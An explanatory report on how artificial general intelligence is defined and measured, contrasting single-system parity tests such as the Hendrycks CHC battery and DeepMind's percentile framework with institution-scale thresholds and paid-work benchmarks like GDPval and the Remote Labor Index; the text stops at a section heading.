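# Two ways to define artificial general intelligence: matching a person on tests, or working at the scale and speed of an institution

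## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can deal with a wide range of problems roughly as well as people can, unlike a program built for one job such as playing chess. Researchers and companies disagree about what the term means beyond that loose idea. Some say AGI arrives when a single AI system matches an ordinary educated adult across a set of mental tests. Others compare what many AI systems can get done together with what a company or a whole research field can. One standard can be much harder to meet than the other, and people often argue about whether AGI exists without saying which one they mean.

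### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by the physicist Mark Gubrud. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and automated industry would let rival states build weapons faster than diplomats could respond. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. His examples ranged from piloting an airplane to organizing and running a factory. He added that such machines can be copied without first needing twenty years of schooling, and that "armies of them can be networked and harnessed to large, complex problems". His account therefore already included both of today's ideas of AGI, as a machine that can replace a human brain and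 as many machines that together can replace an organisation.

The paper did little to spread the phrase. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities and could not settle on a title. As Goertzel (2011) recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for better ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". "Strong AI", the term the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred, also had drawbacks. It implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel learned only some years later that Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" before Legg suggested it.

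*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's own definition, which covers systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones. The definition does not use human ability as a standard. Goertzel still seems to think that no such standard is needed. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told George Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 Scientific American article.

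OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a later and much-quoted definition in its April 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web covered the Charter that month in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026 focus less on AGI than the Charter did and more on present-day questions of power.

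Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly serve the financial interests of those trying to build it. They may well be right about the motives, but that wouldn't make every definition empty. One way to check a definition is to list what a usable one would need to specify and see what is missing.

### The five choices

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three questions open: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. Anyone who defines AGI also has to decide what to judge and how well it must do. The five choices are therefore the unit of evaluation, the comparison class, the range of tasks, the kind of evidence, and the pass mark.

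The unit of evaluation, meaning the thing being judged, could be a bare model, a model with its harness, or a group of agents. A bare model is the trained network that takes in text or images and produces a response. A harness is the software around the model that supplies memory, tools and a way to act. With a suitable harness, a model can work as an agent, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction.

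Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, recommend judging the whole system, since companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and nobody uses the bare model. They admit that this credits the system with abilities that come from its tools. For example, a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They propose giving the human participants the same tools, which partly solves the problem. The choice of harness can change scores greatly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with a standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

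The comparison class is the set of humans the AI is measured against. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses "a well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues would recruit a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a more demanding definition by Suleyman and Bhaskar, which requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill. The class can also be a group, in which case the definition must specify the group's size and equipment. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that a group of people with good enough technology could pass almost any test by first building a superintelligent machine and letting it do the work. To rule this out, they imagine a group limited to the technology of 2010.

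Most definitions restrict the range of tasks to "cognitive" ones, but that term is vague. Burnell and colleagues include seeing and hearing but don't cover touch or smell in any detail. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the DeepMind framework *Levels of AGI* treats physical abilities as adding to a system's generality but not as a requirement. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises this, arguing that a definition that leaves out locomotion is not really general. The OpenAI Charter instead uses economically valuable work as its criterion. On a plain reading, that includes nursing and plumbing as well as programming, and excludes many things people are good at but nobody pays for.

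A definition also has to specify what counts as evidence. One option is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. The alternative is to look at effects in the world, such as finished projects or displaced labour. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI used a measure of this kind, the ability to generate $100 billion in profit. Benchmarks cost less and are easier to repeat. But they nearly always test one agent on its own, and Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, argue that this misses the organisation, which is the unit that matters economically.

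The paper's example is a toy economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Tested alone, a coordinator scores 1, while a coder or a writer scores 1.8. But when the two coordinators join the twelve specialists, total output rises from 165.3 to 182.0, and each coordinator earns more than three times what she would make alone. The numbers were chosen to illustrate a mechanism, so they are not evidence about real firms. The example shows how a ranking by individual tests could put a valuable member of an organisation last.

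The pass mark is the level of performance a system must reach to count as AGI. It is hard to set because AI systems are uneven, or "jagged" as researchers often say, performing far above human level at some things and far below it at others. Hendrycks and colleagues found current systems narrower than well-educated people overall but far ahead of them on some specific tasks. Such a system can pass if the mark applies to its average score but fail if it applies to every ability. Burnell and colleagues assess ten mental faculties separately, and distinguish a system that beats the median person on all ten from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten.

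Musser stresses that generality is also separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considered that enough for AGI, and in 2023 he and Peter Norvig announced that it had arrived.

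The Charter definition seems to leave most of these five choices open. OpenAI wrote "systems", which could mean one agent or ten thousand, and "humans", without specifying whether they are average or expert, alone or in teams. The range of tasks is fairly clear. The pass mark is only partly clear, because "outperform" at "most" work leaves open how to count work. OpenAI did not specify what kind of evidence would count. People could therefore disagree about whether AGI had been achieved and still be using the same definition.

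### One agent or many, one person or an organisation

The first two choices do most to separate the definitions now in use. Crossing them gives four combinations.

| | Compared with one person | Compared with an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | *Parity definition.* An AI takes the same memory, reading and reasoning tests as an educated adult. | An AI runs a shop by itself, and its results are set beside those of a shop with human staff. |
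| **Many agents** | Several specialised agents, none of them general, together cover the tasks one person can routinely do. | *Institutional threshold.* Thousands of agents take on the work of a large company or research field and finish it at least as fast. |

Under a parity definition, AI counts as AGI if it matches human performance across a stated range of tasks. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is a clear example, comparing a single system with a single imagined adult.

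Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the term, describes a real example, a small store in San Francisco that an AI ran autonomously. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in the store's first four months. One failed shop is weak evidence about AI in general, and many human shopkeepers lose money too. But the case shows that running a business tests abilities an exam doesn't, such as keeping up with the rent.

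The combination of many agents and one person is the least familiar. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which would be AGI alone.

In the last cell, AI passes when coordinated agents do the work of an organisation at its scale and pace, or beyond. "Institutional threshold" is this report's label for a family of such proposals. One is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes this as countless highly intelligent models that use computers, complete tasks lasting weeks without supervision, and work with one another. Genewein and colleagues set a more exact requirement. Their system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years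 on a single problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

That last condition involves tempo, the calendar time an organisation needs to complete a given body of work. Genewein and colleagues mention AI translating a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. To judge that tempo, an evaluator would want to know how long a competent software company takes to do the same job. Parity definitions tend to treat speed differently. Hendrycks and colleagues score speed on simple mental tasks, including reaction times. Burnell and colleagues leave response speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, though they want evaluators to measure it. Neither approach measures how long a large project takes from start to finish, including waiting and checking.

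Not every proposal fits neatly into one cell. Genewein and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether their system is one agent or millions of copies. They call it artificial superintelligence (ASI) and keep "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as the median person. So part of the disagreement is over which level of intelligence to call AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call ASI. The two kinds of definition also overlap in authorship. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", is an author of the ten-faculty framework, the superintelligence report and the paper on organisations.

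### How one system can pass and fail

In the toy economy of Imas and colleagues, the average person working alone has a productivity score of about 1.69. An AI that scored 3 would comfortably meet a parity definition, which compares one agent with one average person. But an evenly mixed team of coders and writers, who have opposite strengths, scores 5. Adding more copies of the AI does not close that gap, because every copy has the same weak spots. Unless the copies make up the difference by coordinating better or costing less, the human firm stays ahead and the AI fails the institutional definition.

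AI agents could probably also meet an institutional definition while failing a parity one. Long-term memory is one of the serious weaknesses that Hendrycks and colleagues found when they tested AI systems, and a system that can't retain what it learned last week fails a parity definition that includes memory. A large group of such agents might still do the work of a software company if they kept notes in shared files and a good harness retrieved the right ones when needed. An institutional threshold doesn't require any single agent to match an educated adult.

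Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition, even among definitions that never mention organisations. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, testing it against five families of definition with evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based purely on task performance supported the claim. The families based on graded levels of capability, psychological test batteries, and how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The economic family gave no answer without data on whether AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another judge might reach a different verdict on one or two families. The evidence also predates the much stronger system that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI could point to when they said in September 2026 that AGI had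 arrived. Neither named a definition, so others had to work out what the claim would have to mean.

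## Matching a person across a battery of cognitive tests

Huang and Brockman could have pointed to an existing test, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. The paper defines AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both versatility (the range of things a mind can do) and proficiency (how well it does each of them). Its battery of tests scores an AI system from 0% to 100%, and 100% means AGI.

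### A battery borrowed from intelligence research

Hendrycks and colleagues chose what to test using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many different tests to large groups of people and using factor analysis to find scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at completing number series also tend to be good at logic puzzles, the two tests probably draw on a common ability.

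A century of such work produced a hierarchy with three layers. The bottom layer has more than eighty narrow abilities, such as remembering which unrelated things were paired. These group into about sixteen broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top layer is a single general factor, *g*, which reflects that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-to-one now follow this scheme. Kevin McGrew, who combined two older theories to create it, is a co-author of the AGI definition. The theory has critics within psychology, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to them without discussing their arguments.

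Using an existing theory fixes the list of domains before anyone has seen how a given AI performs, so a company can't pass by choosing tests that suit its system. Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for breadth for this reason. But CHC doesn't specify how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them, or who certifies the result. Aguilera Briones treats those as separate choices, which Hendrycks and colleagues made later and specifically for AI.

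According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the test battery leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from McGrew's list of sixteen and covers ten domains built from the rest, each worth ten points out of a hundred.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
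| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps she is buying are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
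| Long-term memory retrieval | Notice that Napoleon never fought in South Africa when asked about his campaign there | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. Visual processing, for example, gives four points for interpreting images and video, three for generating them, two for visual reasoning such as mentally rotating a shape, and one for scanning a complicated picture, as in solving a maze. The audio tasks include transcribing a talk, repeating a rhythm and deciding whether the made-up words "tref" and "gref" rhyme. Some tasks combine senses. In one, the system watches a stream of images while listening to a stream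 of sounds, and must report when either repeats an earlier item.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of setting a fixed exam. Anyone can then test a system on the tasks, by hand if necessary, using the best benchmarks available at the time. Without fixed questions, developers can't easily train a model to pass, and the descriptions won't go out of date as benchmarks do. But two graders can give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

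The current version of *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a total score of 57%, though many accounts report 58%. The extra point comes from an early version of the paper, which listed 5 points for working memory in the summary table but 4 in the detailed one. Both tables now list 4.

No model after GPT-5 has an official score. The *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 when it was last archived, in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, also took its machine scores from the 2025 table. GPT-5 was more than a year old by then, so it would be a mistake to quote its 57% as the level of AI today.

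The scores for each domain are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the domains closest to school subjects, but 28 of the 70 points for the other domains. It scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. They compare this deficit to amnesia, since the user has to explain everything again in each new conversation.

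The "well-educated adult" is also a more demanding standard than it sounds. A score of 100% means mastering everything in the battery, which, according to the paper, is not the same as having a college degree. The knowledge questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of a particular standing pose in ancient sculpture. Few graduates could answer all of them. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind complain that existing benchmarks of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance. That seems fair here, because the 57% score is relative to an ideal rather than to the measured performance of any group of adults.

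### DeepMind's alternative: percentiles of real people

DeepMind had already tried to define AGI in 2023, in the framework *Levels of AGI*. Its main idea was to separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle, and to mark stages of progress on both. It rated performance by percentiles of human ability but did not specify the tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd regards the list of ten abilities by Hendrycks and colleagues as an improvement on the 2023 requirement that a system handle a vague "wide range" of tasks.

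The March 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues fills the same gap with a different list. Eight of its ten faculties are meant as building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and ability to monitor it, as when a person realises she doesn't know an answer. Executive functions include planning and resisting an impulse. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the building blocks at once.

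DeepMind's list has no separate faculty for school subjects, and knowledge of history or science falls under memory. Social understanding has its own faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several domains, with theory of mind under reasoning and recognising emotions in faces under vision. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred in their battery. A model with GPT-5's strengths would probably look weaker on DeepMind's list, since so many of GPT-5's points came from school subjects.

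Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to keep the test questions private, so that no system can have seen the answers in training, and to have an independent party audit both the tasks and the results. Tasks should vary in format, because an unusual format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same instructions. For each faculty, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those people the AI outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of error.

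The margins matter because the same generative model can give very different answers when it repeats a task, particularly a long one with many steps. Poor questions add uncertainty, as do tests that fail to isolate the faculty they are supposed to measure.

Burnell and colleagues don't combine the ten percentiles into one number. They say a system below the human median on any faculty has significant weaknesses, and one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. The second condition is harder to meet than being "as good as the median person", because an AI that outperforms most people on nine faculties still fails if it is below the median on the tenth. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties correlated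 at 0.5, with scores following the usual bell curve, the share would be about one in eleven.

DeepMind's framework is a better-designed study than the 2025 battery, but nobody has carried it out yet, so it has produced no scores. The three profiles in the paper belong to imaginary systems. The authors say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academic researchers to build private ones.

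### Turning an uneven profile into a verdict

Suppose an AI scores 60 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. Its average score, the arithmetic mean, is 55. The mean counts every point equally, so a high score in one domain can fully offset a low score in another.

Other averages allow less of this compensation. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, which gives about 50. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals (1/60 nine times, plus 1/10), which gives 40. Taking the lowest score as the result allows no compensation, so the system gets 10 regardless of its other nine scores.

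The right rule for combining scores depends on how the abilities work together. If someone buys separate services from an AI, such as translation and arithmetic, an ordinary average is reasonable. If every task needs all ten abilities, the weakest one sets the limit. Real tasks are somewhere in between. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they also liken a mind to an engine held back by its worst component and warn that a sum can hide a critical failure.

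Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns this warning into a formula. All four rules belong to one family, the power means:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *n* is the number of domains, each *s* is a domain score, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The geometric mean takes over at 0, where the formula itself breaks down. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati doesn't pick one value but averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

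$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{AGI}_p\,dp$$

"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". A system whose scores are all equal has a flat curve, and its coherence score is the same as its ordinary average. The more uneven the scores, the faster the curve drops as *p* gets smaller.

| Rule | Nine domains at 60, one at 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 55 | 27 | 58 |
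| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 50 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 49 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati used the earlier version of the GPT-5 scores, so the table has 58 instead of 57. The correction lowers the coherence score by less than one point.

Most of the drop from 58% to 24% comes from GPT-5's zero in a single domain, memory storage. A zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of full marks. Nothing in psychology requires that number. Using 1% of full marks instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to 39% and its coherence score to about 36%, even though 1% is still well below the smallest step in the published scores within a domain, which is 10%. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average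 is three points higher, at 61%, while its coherence score more than doubles to about 55%.

Fourati offers some weak outside evidence for the lower figure. Depending on the version, GPT-5 solved roughly 10% to 18% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. But the percentage of puzzles solved and average proficiency across ten domains are on different scales, and a set of easier puzzles would have matched the higher figure.

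I'd be wary of reading too much into either total, and both Fourati and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend looking beyond a single number.

 

The choice of rule for combining domain scores matters less when the total is 100%. No domain can score above 100%, so the average reaches 100% only when every domain does, and every rule then gives the same result. The cap also means that ability beyond full marks adds nothing to the score. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, and a system that proves famous open theorems would get the same ten points.

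The rules again give different results if the threshold is a little lower. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes AI as already halfway to AGI, with mostly ordinary research and engineering left to do. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, estimates a 50% chance that AI will score at least 95% by the end of 2028. A system could reach 95% with full marks in nine domains and only half marks in memory storage. At 90%, it could have no lasting memory at all, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that such a system would be functionally impaired.

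### Are equal weights arbitrary?

Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that giving each domain ten points amounts to a strong claim that all the abilities matter equally. A slow system can still learn and reason, while a system that retains nothing can't build on experience. In people, reasoning also correlates strongly with general intelligence (*g*), and processing speed less so.

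Reynolds would set the weights by combining these human correlations with a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. The correlations would count for 60% to 90% of the result. One illustrative set of weights gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%. Hendrycks and colleagues had already acknowledged that their weights were one of many possible configurations, and said they chose equal weights to favour breadth.

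With Reynolds's weights, the published scores would give GPT-5 about 64% and GPT-4 about 30%, not far from the original 57% and 27%. GPT-5 does better partly because Reynolds gives memory storage a weight of 7%, down from 10% in the original, even though Reynolds's argument began with the importance of memory. This mismatch suggests that weights are the wrong tool. If a mind without lasting memory isn't generally intelligent, then memory should be a condition for passing, and changing its weight can't make it one.

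How the domains are divided has a similar effect. CHC treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability, but the battery splits it into two domains worth twenty points together. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score to about 61%.

Leaving domains out changes the score more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also uses CHC to score the generality of AI systems, but it covers memory and speed in a separate part of the evaluation. Without the four memory and speed domains, GPT-5 would have 46 of 60 points in the Hendrycks battery, or 77%. The LAPITHS framework is for interpreting AI performance in the light of human cognition and doesn't try to define AGI. Still, the two groups started from the same theory of intelligence and disagreed about whether a measure of generality should include memory.

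### What a human test measures in a machine

Tests designed for people rely on human abilities being correlated, which lets a psychologist learn a lot from a short test. Someone who can write a clear essay, for example, can almost certainly also say which letter is missing from "do_r". For a machine, success at one task is much weaker evidence of success at a related one. GPT-4 got full marks for writing and none for the missing-letter task. It takes in text as chunks that are often whole words, so it has trouble identifying the letters inside them.

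Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to. Training data make the problem worse. A person who solves a puzzle for the first time has probably reasoned about it, but a model may have seen the answer or many similar puzzles in training.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial reply. Their battery tests many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring one from another, so GPT-4's trouble with letters appears in its score. They advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, and they treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient. They also cite studies in which many AI capabilities rise together with the computation used in training. Those studies show that AI abilities are related, but models can improve overall and keep the same gaps, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did with memory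 storage.

Burnell and colleagues try to avoid the problem by asking what a system can accomplish, regardless of how. For memory, they would measure how much information a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. Human psychology separates short-term from long-term memory, but that distinction comes from how brains work and may not fit machines. Their approach seems better, though it doesn't fully remove the doubt. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects an AI's performance on practical tasks. Researchers who test AI on professional work measure that performance directly.

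### When tools stand in for a missing ability

An AI with no lasting memory can still appear to remember. Its developers can put the whole history of a project into its context window, the text that a model can use at once. They can also store documents in a database and have the system look up relevant passages before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because the system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and aren't enough for work that builds up over days or weeks. They also argue that looking things up in a database doesn't replace a memory that changes with experience. A real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it learns.

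To expose the difference, Reynolds proposes teaching the system something, ending the session, waiting a day or more, and testing it again without the stored context or the database. If a score of 70% falls to 30%, the first result measured those supports and not the system. Reynolds would report this durability separately from two other kinds of stability: whether the overall pattern of strengths stays the same when testing conditions change, and whether the system corrects its own mistakes over repeated attempts.

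DeepMind's approach leads to the opposite verdict on many of the same systems. Burnell and colleagues count the notes and the search function as part of the system if they are built into the product. They point out that the human brain also consists of distinct but connected parts. Musser likewise describes language models' ability to call other programs as a way to make up for their weaknesses.

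Suppose an assistant writes a summary of every conversation to a file and consults it the next morning. It remembers its user's preferences, but forgets them if someone deletes the file. On Reynolds's test it has learned nothing. DeepMind would say it has a memory and ask how good that memory is. People also lose information when they lose a notebook, but a person without one can still learn the way to a new office. So it is probably more useful to compare how well the assistant handles things that nobody thought to write down, such as a skill it picked up through practice. Hendrycks and colleagues include a similar task, in which the system has to apply a procedure it learned earlier that week. If a system with notes can do that reliably, for months and at reasonable cost, it is hard to say what ability it lacks.

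A claim that a system matches a person should state which tools the system had. Aguilera Briones finds a related gap in the 2025 definition, which doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. Most tests supply the task, but an adult with a job also has to notice when there is something to do.

### Senses and bodies

Abilities involving images and sound account for 12 of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4. The version of GPT-4 in the table could not process images or sound, so it scored zero on both. The total therefore partly measures which kinds of input a company has connected to its model.

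Whether that is a fault depends on what general intelligence includes. A blind adult would lose most of the ten points for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each additional one probably helps. They also point out that some AI systems have senses that people don't, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that tests based on human abilities give no credit for them.

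The tests of sight and hearing don't require the AI to move anything in the physical world. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skill to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or moving parts. The exclusion isn't complete, since one of their speed tasks is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. DeepMind's taxonomy, by contrast, lists motor control, including control of a robot's body, under generation.

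*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) argues for including the body. It cites extensive cognitive science research for the view that higher thought is rooted in perception and action, and can't be understood apart from a creature's interactions with its surroundings. On this view, a system without a body lacks part of what makes thinking possible, as well as the ability to handle objects. That paper and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* therefore both add a sensory and motor domain to the cognitive ones.

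If thinking depends on having a body, a system without one should do badly on tasks about space and physical objects, even when it needs no hands to answer. The existing battery could help test this because it contains several such tasks. In one, the system has to choose the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, and in another it has to work out whether the refrigerator is on the left of someone facing the kitchen window. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning. The theory could explain that score, but the model may simply have been poor at interpreting images. If a later system with no body got full marks, that would be stronger evidence against the theory than GPT-5's zero is for it.

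Even then, an employer couldn't tell from a perfect score whether an AI could do physical work, because the Hendrycks battery leaves out physical skill. Todd mentions making a sandwich as something AI still couldn't do, but the battery tests only whether an AI knows if making one takes longer than baking bread.

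## Matching people at paid work

The definition in OpenAI's Charter would require testing an AI on "most economically valuable work". Nobody can do that, so researchers collect samples of paid work, have AI systems attempt them, and compare the results with what people produced. Four well-known tests do this in different ways, but all of them cover only work that a person can do on a computer, a limit that isn't in the Charter's wording.

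### Comparing finished work

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, introduced OpenAI's own test of the same name in September 2025. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP), and its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. The full set has 1,320 tasks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In each task, the AI produces something like a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert in the field then sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the AI and one by a human professional, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

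Scores have risen quickly. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons. The best model in later results reached roughly 74%.

That figure counts ties as well as wins, so experts didn't necessarily prefer the AI's work three times out of four. A model that wins 30% of its comparisons, ties 40% and loses 30% is level with the professionals, but it scores 70% if ties count as successes and 30% if only wins do. The public leaderboard reports both kinds of score, so two people can quote very different numbers for the same model.

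Graders may also give too much weight to presentation. The Decoder points out that in the 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons involving PowerPoint files and 46% of those involving PDFs, but did much worse on plain text. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. The Decoder suspects that neat formatting impressed the graders, though models could also be better at the kinds of task that call for slides.

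GDPval also tests only the parts of a job that produce a file. Its 44 occupations include concierges and police supervisors, but a concierge's ability to calm an angry guest doesn't affect the score.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that many tasks don't justify paying for the best models. Their benchmark therefore covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to follow the most advanced models, but it would be a worse test for the Charter definition, which refers to most of the work that has economic value rather than the work where AI pays best.

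A GDPval task has a clear assignment and calls for a limited piece of work. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched in October 2025, uses whole freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, which together represent over 6,000 hours of professional work and are worth more than $140,000. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. In another, the AI has to produce a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with a recorded voiceover as the only input.

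Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the benchmark launched. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, put the top rate at 16.1% in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out after that, so the best current rate is probably higher.

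Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until it judged the work acceptable or the budget ran out. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, nearly as much as the human cost on a typical project.

An attractive appearance can mislead evaluators here too. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, which an evaluator would notice only by opening it in the right program. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models. On newer ones, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It mostly ranked the AI models correctly, but its acceptance rates were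 two to three times as high as people's, so relying on them would overstate how much of this work AI could do.

### How long a task, and how often

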